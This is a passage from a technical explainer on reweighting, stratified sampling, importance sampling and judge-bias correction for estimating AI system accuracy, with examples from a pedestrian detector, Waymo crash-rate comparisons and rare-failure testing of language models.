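Matching the weather multiplies the weights of the wet cases by 4 and those of the dry cases by two thirds. Children then make up only 8.3% of the weighted total, so the next step multiplies the weights of their cases by 2.4 and reduces those of the adults' cases. This moves the wet share slightly off its target, to 38%, and a few more rounds bring both shares to their targets.

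Raking gives children in the wet 5.1% of the weight, while multiplying the two totals would have given 8%. The raked figure is lower because raking keeps the pattern in the log, where children are rarer in the wet than in the dry. If the city's children walk to school in any weather, 5.1% will be too low.

Such a mistake matters only if the combination is unusually easy or hard. If the detector is less accurate on children by the same number of points in wet and dry weather, every table with the right totals gives the same overall accuracy. If it loses a further 10 points on children in wet weather, and that combination's true share is 8%, raking overstates overall accuracy by 0.029 × 0.10, or about 0.3 points.

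### Density ratios for continuous features

Rainfall, distance and brightness have no natural categories. A tester can cut them into bands, or give each case a weight that varies smoothly with its features x:

weight = density of x in the target/density of x in the test.

With a few separate conditions, this is the same as tₖ/qₖ. With many features, neither density is known, but their ratio is easier to estimate than the densities themselves. One way is to train a classifier to tell the city's recordings from the log's. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a recording a 0.8 probability of coming from the city, that recording's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method doesn't require marking the pedestrians in the city's recordings.

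*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's score on a new programming benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one, without running any of the new tests. The method uses the text of each task as its features, turns that text into a vector of numbers, and estimates how common such vectors are in each benchmark. The ratios between these estimates give the weights. For four versions of CodeLlama, an older family of programming models, the predicted correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average and 1.9% at worst. For the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, the average error was 2.15%.

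The method assumes that both benchmarks grade answers in the same way. It also corrects only for differences that the vectors capture. If two tasks have similar wording but differ greatly in difficulty, they get similar weights, and the method doesn't correct for the difference in difficulty.

### Trimming large weights

A case that is common in the target but very rare in the test can have an enormous density ratio, and a few such cases may determine the whole estimate. Shi and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which is called *trimming*. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

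If the company trims the weight of 7.5 to 5, rain at night has about 11% of the total weight instead of 15%. The estimate then converges to 0.906, which is 1.5 points too high, but the standard error with 1,000 cases falls from 0.019 to 0.016. Counting both bias and random error, trimming at 5 helps only if the log has fewer than about 540 cases. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is 0.016 with trimming and 0.006 without it. The ceiling on weights should therefore rise as the log grows, and any report of the result should state the ceiling.

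### What reweighting takes for granted

Reweighting works only if every condition in the target occurs in the test, because an untested condition has no result to weight. *InformedXRD* (Friedman, Baggett and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its claims about crystal-classification models to the 46 of 99 symmetry groups that its benchmark covers.

The logged cases in each condition must also resemble the target's cases in that condition, at least in difficulty. Reweighting changes how much the rainy cases count overall, but not what share of them are drizzle. The large vaccine surveys had the same problem, and their estimates were still far too high after weighting by age and other traits.

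### Precision, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is an average over cases, so accuracy on the target mix equals the average of the accuracies in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of cases in that mix. Many other measures can't be calculated from their values in each condition this way.

*Precision* is the share of a system's alarms that are correct. Suppose the company also counts the detector's false alarms, in a test with 100 pedestrians in clear daylight and 100 in rain at night. In daylight the detector finds 98 pedestrians and gives 2 false alarms, so its precision is 0.98. In rain at night it finds 60 and gives 140 false alarms, so its precision is 0.30. The average of the two precisions is 0.64, but across both conditions 158 of 300 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.53. Rain at night has two thirds of the weight in the combined precision because it produces two thirds of the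 alarms, although it has only half of the pedestrians.

The remedy is to weight the counts before calculating precision. For the city, that means weighting the correct and false alarms separately by condition, then dividing the weighted correct alarms by the weighted total. The city also needs a wider target mix than its shares of pedestrians, which don't cover the moments when no pedestrian is present but a false alarm can still happen.

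*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows how strongly precision depends on the mix of positive and negative cases. Its example is a classifier that finds 80% of positive cases and correctly rejects 90% of negative ones. The classifier's precision is 0.889 when half of the cases are positive but 0.008 when one in 1,000 is, even though it works the same way on both mixes. The F1 score, which combines precision with *recall* (the share of positive cases found), falls from 0.842 to 0.016. Accuracy moves only from 0.85 to 0.90, because it is a weighted average of the 80% and the 90%.

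*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) describes a benchmark for matching companies to their owners, in which pairs of company records are grouped by how much their names have in common. A program that labels every pair a match has an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100 on pairs with identical names and 18.5 on pairs that share a distinctive word, because true matches are far more common among the identical names. Gupta therefore reports recall for each group.

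Recall can be averaged across groups, as long as each group is weighted by its share of the true matches. The best program found 100% of the matches with identical names, 49.9% of those with a shared word and 4.2% of those with nothing in common. Weighted by the benchmark's own proportions, its overall recall is about 67%. If half of a buyer's matches have nothing in common and the rest are split evenly between the other two groups, the buyer could expect about 40%. The pedestrian detector's accuracy is also a recall, since every case is a pedestrian.

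The AUC (another name for AUROC) of combined results isn't a weighted average of the AUCs for each condition either, because it also compares positive cases from one condition with negative cases from another. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a model to find breast cancer in X-ray images. Its AUC was 0.838 on American images and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on both together, which is higher than any weighted average of the first two figures.

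The British test set had been enriched with cancers, which made up 31.4% of its screening examinations, compared with 0.9% of the American ones. The model had learned to give British images higher scores, which made it more likely to rank a British cancer above a healthy American breast. No clinic needs to make that comparison, so separate AUCs for the two countries are more useful to a hospital. A tester who wants a combined AUC for a target mix can compute it from the individual cases, counting each pair by the product of the weights of its two cases.

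### Human drivers on Waymo's streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses reweighting to compare its cars with human drivers. It compares the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, a rate that can be averaged like accuracy, but weighted by miles instead of cases. The comparison needs reweighting because crash rates vary by district and hour, and a taxi fleet's mix of places and times differs from that of other drivers.

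Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided three counties into squares of about 1.3 square kilometres. For each one they calculated the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts. They then averaged these rates according to Waymo's mileage:

matched human rate = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + m₃r₃ + …)/(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …),

where m is the number of miles that Waymo drove in a square and r is the human crash rate there. This is post-stratification applied to the human drivers. Their own shares of miles are the test mix, Waymo's are the target mix, and a human crash in a given square counts tₖ/qₖ times.

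In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. Depending on the severity of the crashes, the increase in that city ranged from 10% to 47%, though for fatal crashes it was within the margin of error. The adjustment raised the human rate by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix and changed it by −7% to +34% in Los Angeles.

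Most of these adjustments raise the human crash rate, which makes Waymo's cars look better, but the method doesn't always favour the company. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district where people crash less often than in the rest of the city, so matching initially lowered the human rate. The matched rate rose as the service spread into the busy north-east, so each figure applies only to the period of driving it was calculated for.

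The researchers also matched San Francisco by time of day, using human mileage from 2016:

| Time of day | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo's miles | Weight | Human crash rate relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 am | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 6–9 am | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 9 am–3:30 pm | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 3:30–6:30 pm | 20.4% | 29.2% | 1.43 | 0.99 |
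| 6:30 pm–3 am | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.68 | 1.25 |

Multiplying Waymo's shares by the relative crash rates and adding the products gives about 1.08. Chen and colleagues report 1.07, and the small gap is probably due to rounding in the table. The correction is modest, but the last period combines early evening with the hours when bars close. Chen and colleagues warn that such coarse groups tend to hide part of the effect.

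### Matching by place and hour

Two years later, Waymo's researchers had traffic data detailed enough to match by place, time of day and day of the week together. *Do time of day and day of week matter …?* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) covered 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends. Those hours account for 1.5% of human miles but about four times that share of Waymo's miles, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*.

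People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall population. Compared with this matched rate, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 86% fewer in which an airbag opened and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers even without the matching, but the matching makes the difference larger. Waymo's rate is 18% of the matched human rate. If the matched rate is 1.41 to 1.71 times the unmatched one, Waymo's rate is 25% to 31% of the unmatched rate. The cars would then have 69% to 75% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

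### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 60% to 75%.

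In those years Waymo had to report even tiny bumps to the government, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The three researchers therefore read every crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared the same urban areas and years and left out motorways, but they did not match by district or hour because the human mileage data wasn't broken down by either. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which is consistent with Waymo's cars doing more of their driving at night than people do.

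The pooled human rate also weights the four cities by their shares of human driving rather than of Waymo's driving. The results by city can be reweighted to Waymo's shares, which are about 56% for Phoenix, 32% for San Francisco, 10% for Los Angeles and 1% for Austin. This lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities makes little difference here.

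The choice of area within a city matters much more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 2.40 per million miles and a Waymo rate of 1.56, which is 35% lower. They define San Francisco as the whole built-up area around the city, while Waymo's researchers used only the county, which is the dense city itself, and found a human rate of 5.86 before matching and 8.08 after. Compared with those rates, 1.56 would be 73% or 81% lower. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the years and types of vehicle they include, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the effect of the choice of area.

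For crashes with injuries, the institute found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's matched figure of 82%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies count injury crashes differently and only one of them matches by place and hour. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This lowers the injury count even if the driving is no better, and weighting by place or time can't correct for it.

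The institute's researchers are independent of Waymo, but they too had to rely on the company's mileage and crash reports. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this problem by comparing which types of crash occur instead of how many. Jang used entropy balancing, a method related to raking, to weight a national sample of human crashes to resemble the driverless cars' conditions. With or without the weights, single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The same was true of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, but that result depends on how a language model sorted the crash reports. A cruder check without the model supported that result before weighting but not after.

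### The miles Waymo drove and the miles everyone drives

Matching human drivers to Waymo's miles estimates how many crashes average local drivers would have had on the miles that Waymo's cars drove. This is the right comparison for estimating the service's effect on its cities so far. Waymo describes it as a comparison with the status quo, since the human rates include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is less suitable for a passenger whose alternative was a taxi with a sober professional driver.

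How the cars would do if they drove everyone's miles is a different question, and it needs the opposite weighting. The human rate then stays as it is, and Waymo's own crash rates have to be averaged according to where and when people drive:

Waymo's rate on everyone's miles = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …,

where h is the share of human miles in a given place and time and v is Waymo's crash rate there.

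The reduction in crashes for Waymo's cars varies by city, so the overall figure depends on how the cities are weighted. In Waymo's figures up to December 2025, which are matched to human driving by location only, the reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco, 80% in Austin, 71% in Phoenix and 64% in Los Angeles. The overall reduction is 82%. San Francisco strongly affects it because the city has about 60% of the crashes expected of human drivers, though only 31% of Waymo's miles. If 60% of the miles were in Los Angeles, 30% in Phoenix and 5% in each of the other two cities, the same crash rates in each city would give an overall reduction of 70%. This hypothetical mix changes only the cities' shares of the miles, and the driving within each city still reflects where Waymo's customers wanted to go.

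Waymo's cars would probably still do better than human drivers on any mix of the hours they have driven. Scanlon and colleagues found that the cars had fewer injury and airbag crashes in every period of the week they examined, and reweighting can't reverse an advantage that holds in every condition. The size of the advantage is much harder to estimate. People do much of their driving in places and at times where Waymo has few miles, so its few crashes there would get large weights and make the estimate imprecise.

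Reweighting cannot account for driving conditions that are missing from the results. These comparisons leave out motorways, where 22% of the human crashes in the institute's data happened, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that their result may not hold in places where Waymo has not yet driven.

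## Testing failure-prone cases more often and weighting them back

A tester who knows roughly where a system fails can test failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This helps most when failures are rare, because the system then gets nearly every case in an ordinary random test right.

A hypothetical language model receives a risky kind of prompt 1% of the time and fails on 9% of those prompts. Those prompts account for 90% of its failures, so its overall failure rate is (0.01 × 0.09)/0.9 = 0.001. It fails on about 1 in 9,900 of the other prompts.

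In 10,000 prompts drawn at their natural frequencies, a tester can expect ten failures. The estimated failure rate then has a standard error of about 0.0003, or 32% of the rate itself. Suppose instead that each draw has a 22% chance of coming from the risky group, which is roughly what Neyman allocation would give. The tester can then expect about 200 failures. Each risky prompt gets a weight of 0.01/0.22 = 0.045 and each other prompt a weight of 0.99/0.78 = 1.27. These are the weights tₖ/qₖ used for reweighting, except that here the tester chooses qₖ. The relative standard error falls to 13%, a precision that would take about 60,000 prompts to reach with natural sampling.

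| Share of draws from the risky group | Weight of a risky prompt | Weight of any other prompt | Relative standard error with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 22% | 0.045 | 1.27 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.020 | 1.98 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.011 | 9.9 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 99 | 100% |

A tester who takes half the draws from the risky group and forgets the weights will report a failure rate of about 0.045, which is 45 times too high. With the weights, the same test is almost as good as the one that takes 22% of its draws from that group.

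Giving the risky group 90% of the draws, to match its share of the failures, is no better than sampling at random. It leaves only 1,000 draws for all the other prompts. Those draws will usually contain no failure, and when they do contain one, it counts 9.9 times.

### The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators

Each case can also have its own chance of selection. Write πᵢ for the probability that case i enters the test, and yᵢ for its result, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a pool of N cases, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the failure rate is

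(1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the tested cases.

A case with a one-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times if it is selected. In general, case i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ, the same as in a complete count. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any selection probabilities, as long as the tester knows them and every case that could fail has some chance of selection.

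The weights 1/πᵢ add up to N only on average. The *Hájek estimator*, also called the self-normalised estimator, divides by their actual total instead:

(the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ)/(the sum of 1/πᵢ).

This introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the test grows, but usually makes the estimate steadier when the probabilities are very unequal.

The difference can be large for a system that is nearly always right. Suppose the tester in the example uses the 22% design and applies the unnormalised formula to the right answers instead of the failures. The estimated accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and exceeds 100% in about four tests out of ten. Estimating the failure rate and subtracting it from one gives a standard error of 0.013 points. The Hájek estimator gives the same result either way, because its estimates of accuracy and failure rate always add up to one. Its standard error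 here is also about 0.013 points.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to cases that a tester generates instead of picking them from a list. If P is the probability of a prompt in the target mix and Q is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimated failure rate is the average, over all draws, of

(1 if the system fails, 0 if not) × P/Q.

If every prompt either always failed or never did, the best Q would draw only failing prompts, in proportion to their natural frequency. Every draw would then contribute exactly the true failure rate, so the estimate would have no error, but the tester would have to know all the failures in advance. When prompts fail only some of the time, the best Q is proportional to the natural frequency multiplied by the square root of the failure probability. For the invented model, that puts 23% of the draws in the risky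 group.

Adaptive methods start without this knowledge and learn Q from the failures they find. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used one to measure very rare errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that language models now almost always solve. They turned nine of the problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The method works as follows:

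1. Start by drawing every possible value of each name and number with equal probability.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and find the ones on which the model fails.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q, and calculate what share of the weighted failures each value accounts for.
4. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contains no failures, leave them alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for ten rounds in all.
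6. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that some draws still come from everywhere.
7. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted draws.

Testing failure-prone cases more often worked because the failures clustered in particular versions of a problem. One problem gives a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made 86% of its errors on the versions with one cup in the ratio. In one example, it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for. In a problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, made 82% of its errors on versions with the fraction 2/7.

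Kim and colleagues compared how many prompts importance sampling and uniform sampling needed to reach equally narrow confidence intervals, including the prompts used for learning. Across 17 model-template pairs, uniform sampling needed between 1.0 and 156 times as many prompts as importance sampling, with a median of 4.6 and a second-highest figure of 17. These figures are for the setting with the most votes per prompt and 10% of the original distribution mixed in.

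The votes matter because a "failure" in this study is a wrong majority vote among several answers to the same prompt. On the template where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the factor of 156, each vote combined 16 answers. The factor was only 2.8 with eight answers and 1.1 with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the mistakes the model makes nearly every time, which are easier to target. Chatbot users normally get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to save less in that case. They also resampled stored answers instead of generating new ones for each trial, and reported the savings at the best batch sizes they tried, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand.

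The sampling distribution they give as ideal is proportional to each prompt's share of all failures. That is the best choice only if each prompt either always fails or never does. For the invented model, it puts 90% of draws in the risky group, which gains nothing. Majority voting brings each prompt closer to always or never failing, and the small steps and final mixing keep the search from fully reaching this distribution.

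A precise enough test can separate models that look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 0.061%. These rates are for a target mix in which all names and numbers are equally likely. Testing failure-prone prompts more often hardly helped where failures were common and spread out. On another template, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of prompts, the method needed about as many prompts as uniform sampling.

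### From image classifiers to code models

*Active testing* chooses which cases to label based on where errors seem likely, often one at a time, and corrects the estimate for that choice. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduced DeepEST, an early version for neural networks. DeepEST picks the first case at random. For each later case, it has an 80% chance of using a warning signal, such as low confidence or a large distance from the training data, and a 20% chance of picking at random from the remaining cases. Every remaining case therefore has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, which prevents extreme weights. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

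*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) introduced five methods and compared them with DeepEST, simple random sampling and one other method. DeepEST was again among the best at finding errors but was no longer competitive at estimating accuracy. Stratified random sampling often gave the best accuracy estimates.

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether such findings hold for language models that classify computer code. They tested 17 fine-tuned models on three tasks: recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security flaws, and identifying technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). They combined 12 selection methods with seven warning signals and compared them with simple random sampling. The table gives typical errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, with 200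 labelled cases. The ranges cover the seven signals.

| Method | Matching code | Technical debt | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Stratified sampling (the best variant) | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 4.9–8.8 | 8.4–9.6 |
| Unequal probabilities, Horvitz–Thompson | 1.9–34.9 | 5.6–9.6 | 5.3–11.5 |
| Unequal probabilities, Hájek | 3.0–6.8 | 5.8–10.4 | 5.1–8.9 |

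The last two methods select cases in the same way, but one uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the other uses the Hájek estimator. Across the 21 combinations of task and signal, each had the lower error ten times and they tied once. The Hájek estimator's largest error was 10 points, compared with 35 for Horvitz–Thompson. Only one of these 42 results had a lower error than simple random sampling.

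The older findings about finding errors mostly held. DeepEST was the best method overall, and low confidence was among the most useful signals. But DeepEST's advantage over random sampling was much smaller than in 2021. In the code-matching task, it found 63 to 88 errors in 200 cases, compared with 41 for random sampling. For security flaws, it found 71 to 95, compared with 77, so with a poor signal it did worse than random sampling. A fivefold advantage would have been impossible there, because random sampling already found errors in more than a third of the cases.

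The findings about estimating accuracy only partly held. Several older methods didn't reliably beat random sampling, and the signals that worked best for images weren't consistently the best for code. Most of these models get between 42% and 75% of cases right. When failures are that common, unequal sampling helps little, and the weights still add random error.

### Correcting an automatic judge with a few human labels

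Warning signals can also help after sampling. Many developers have a language model grade every answer, which is cheap, but the grades may be systematically too high or too low. Developers can correct this bias by having people label a small random sample of the answers.

Suppose an automatic judge accepts 90% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. People check 200 of these at random and accept 160, or 80%. The judge accepts 182 of the same 200, or 91%, so it is 11 points too generous on them. The corrected estimate is 90 − 11 = 79%. This is the *difference estimator*:

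average judge score over all answers + average of (human label − judge score) over the answers that people checked.

The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's errors cancel on average between the two terms. This holds only if the human-labeled sample is random and nobody tuned the judge on those labels. The correction does not remove sampling bias in the pool itself.

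The precision the judge adds depends on how often it disagrees with people. If it disagrees with them on 26 of the 200 answers, the standard error falls from 2.8 points with human labels alone to 2.4, about the same improvement as adding 70 human labels. If it disagrees on 40 answers and its scores are still 11 points too high overall, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the company would do better to use the human labels alone.

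One remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a number b in both terms. Setting b = 0 gives the plain human average, and b = 1 gives the full difference estimator. The best b is the covariance between human labels and judge scores, divided by the variance of the scores. In the two cases above, it is 0.76 and 0.33, and the estimate using 200 human labels is then as precise as a plain average of about 283 and 212 labels, respectively.

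Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a formula for the best possible gain when estimating accuracy on one kind of question:

gain = 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²).

Here π is the share of answers that people label, and R² is the share of the variation in the human labels that the automatic scores explain. If people label only a small part of the pool, each label is worth 1.1 labels used without the scores when R² is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9.

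A judge can agree with people often and still have a low R². In the first case above, the judge agrees with people on 87% of answers, but its R² is only 0.29. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with people on 80% of them and explain none of the variation in their verdicts.

Combining several signals can reduce error much more than using one. Zhang and colleagues estimated how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty, using 50 to 200 labels from 500 questions in each of eight benchmarks. Compared with using the labels alone, adding six signals, including judge scores and comparisons with other models' answers, reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5.5 on average, while adding only the main judge's score reduced it by a factor of 1.05. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was far more capable than the models under test, so the signals were probably better than those available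 for testing a leading model.

### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

*Prediction-powered inference* is a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many automatic predictions in this way and calculate a confidence interval. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) applied the correction separately in each stratum, using a different value of b for each. This helps when a judge is too generous on one kind of answer and too strict on another. They prove that for large samples, with proportional allocation and the same b in every stratum, stratifying never increases the variance. It reduces the variance if either the average human label or the average judge score differs between strata.

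They tested the method on summaries in several languages, where people had judged whether the source document supported each summary. With 300 human labels, the method gave an interval about as narrow as 600 human labels alone would have given. But they compared it only with human labels alone and with the unstratified correction, so some of the gain may have come from the stratified sampling.

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the two sources of gain separately. In eight comparisons based on human preferences between answers, using a judge's scores only to form strata reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%, and using them only to correct the estimate reduced it by 5% to 38%. Combining the two methods adds little because both use the same information. With ten strata per group of tasks, even the best linear correction, calculated with hindsight from all the human labels, reduced the error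 by only a further 1% to 5% across these comparisons and 19 question-answering systems. Fitting a separate correction in each stratum from the available labels increased the error by 3% to 9% in the preference comparisons, because each stratum had too few labels to estimate b reliably.

One active testing method picks the individual answers on which the automatic score is least certain and adjusts its choices after a pilot. It beat the same method with uniform selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat a proportional stratified sample for only four. It also controls the number of labels only on average, and it exceeded the budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs.

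More accurate estimates of individual systems can still lead to a worse choice between them. Neyman allocation based on the automatic scores had improved most of the 19 estimates, but it made the wrong system look best in 2.8% of simulated tests, compared with 0.9% for proportional allocation. With 100 labels per system instead of 250, the rates were 14.2% and 10.1%. Part of the reason is that the estimates for different systems erred in the same direction less often, so less of the error cancelled in comparisons.

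### Large weights and missed failures

A single failure that was unlikely to be selected can badly distort a weighted estimate. In a test of 200 cases, a failure with an average chance of selection adds 0.5 percentage points to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate, while one with a hundredth of that chance adds 50. Such failures occur when a system is confidently wrong, because a method that favors low-confidence cases gives them almost no chance of selection. This may be why the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the code-matching task was off by 35 points with one measure of uncertainty.

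A poor guess about which cases fail most often makes the estimate only slightly less precise if the tester oversamples those cases moderately. If the supposedly risky prompts in the invented example failed no more often than the rest, giving them 22% of the draws would raise the relative standard error from 32% to 35%, while giving them 90% would raise it to 99%.

The mixing in step 6 above, called *defensive sampling*, limits both dangers. If 30% of draws come from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the design with 90% of draws from the risky group, this mixing lowers that group's share to 63% and the relative standard error from 32% to 17%. Kim and colleagues tried mixing in 10%, 30% and 50% and found broadly similar savings.

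Mixing matters more when a prompt has many parts. After ten rounds of their method, any one value keeps at least about 35% of its original probability. But a prompt with five varying parts, none of which has appeared in a failure, could keep only about 0.5%. If the model fails on that prompt for some other reason, the search is unlikely to catch the failure.

The confidence interval may not reveal this. Suppose the tester takes 99% of the 10,000 draws from the risky group. About 100 draws remain for the other prompts, and in 99% of such tests none of these draws is a failure. The estimate is then about 0.0009, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.00084 to 0.00096, which excludes the true rate of 0.001. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 99 raises the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but a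 single test will almost certainly give a figure that is too low and looks precise.

Liu, Zou and colleagues observed a milder form of this in practice. When they used pilot results to choose the allocation and combined the labels in an unbiased way, the variance estimate was also unbiased, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimate was usually too small and occasionally much too large, with a median between 55% and 75% of the correct value. Replacing it with the correct variance, which a tester wouldn't know, raised coverage to between 94% and 95%.

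If the tester in the example never draws from the other prompts, the estimate settles at 0.0009 however long the test runs. It misses only a tenth of the failures because the tester's guess about the risky group was good. If that group caused just half of the failures, the estimate would be half the true rate.

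## Checking the conditions, the frequencies and the report

Stratifying or reweighting gives the right accuracy only if the target mix is right, the test covers every condition, and the tested cases within each condition are typical of the target cases in that condition. The test results alone don't show whether any of this is true.

### Errors in the target mix

Moving weight between two conditions changes the estimate by the weight moved times the gap in accuracy. Suppose the city has 5 percentage points more rain at night than its records suggest, and 5 points less clear daylight. The estimate for the pedestrian detector is then too high by

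0.05 × (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.019.

If the records overstate rain at night by the same amount, the estimate is 0.019 too low. Confusing clear daylight with rain by day would cause an error of only 0.0065, so the share of rain at night needs the most careful check.

Shares estimated from a sample have random error. If the city classifies 200 random recordings of pedestrians in front of cars, the standard error of the share for rain at night is about 2.5 percentage points. Together, the errors in all three shares give the accuracy estimate a standard error of 0.0095, which is the standard deviation of the three accuracies across the city's mix (0.134) divided by √200. Reweighting 10,000 logged cases gives a standard error of only 0.006, so in this example the city's counts add more uncertainty than the test results do. Classifying more recordings would reduce that uncertainty with little work, because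 nobody has to check what the detector did in them.

Shares based on judgement have no standard error. The tester can instead recalculate the accuracy estimate for several plausible mixes and publish the range, much as AcuityBench did with its medical cases.

The mix of places can change an overall crash rate. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) counted 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from June 2025 to April 2026, including minor ones. The rate per million miles was 2.90 in Phoenix, 6.98 in San Francisco, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin. The overall rate was 5.59, but it would be 6.8 if the four cities were weighted equally. Phoenix had 134 crashes, while the combined rate of the other three cities would predict about 345.

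The city rates are uncertain because the government's crash file doesn't include mileage. Jang divided Waymo's total miles among the cities according to their shares of all its driving up to December 2025. Austin's share had been growing, from about 1% in the insurance institute's data for 2021 to 2024 to 6.3% by the end of 2025. Waymo therefore probably drove more miles there recently, and had a lower crash rate there, than this method estimates.

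### A condition with no cases

If the log contains no pedestrians in the rain at night, the other two conditions contribute 0.588 + 0.2125 = 0.8005 to the target accuracy. Rain at night could add anything from 0, if the detector misses everyone, to 0.15, if it misses nobody. The target accuracy therefore lies between 0.8005 and 0.9505. The width of that range, 0.15, is the untested condition's share of the target mix, so adding cases from the other conditions can't reduce it.

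Leaving the condition out and scaling up the other weights gives 0.8005/0.85 = 0.942, which is 5 points too high. This would be correct only if the detector did as well in the rain at night as it does on average in the other conditions. Overestimates are probably more common than underestimates, since conditions missing from a test are often missing from the training data too.

An explicit assumption can narrow the range. If the detector is no better in rain at night than in rain by day, the upper limit falls to 0.928. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) takes a similar approach to estimating a treatment's effect when some kinds of people almost always or almost never receive it. It estimates the effect for the people who can be compared and uses worst-case limits for the rest. In simulations with poor overlap, its ranges were narrower than the intervals from methods that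 estimated a single effect for everyone.

Even a small test of the missing condition is much more useful than an assumption. With 100 pedestrians in the rain at night, the 95% margin of error for that condition is nearly 10 points, but it adds only 1.4 points to the margin for the city because the condition has 15% of the weight.

### Differences hidden inside a condition

Suppose that in the rain at night the detector finds 75% of pedestrians on lit streets and 45% on unlit ones, and that the log contains equal numbers of each. Its accuracy in the condition is 0.60, as before. If 80% of the city's rainy-night pedestrians are on unlit streets, its accuracy there is

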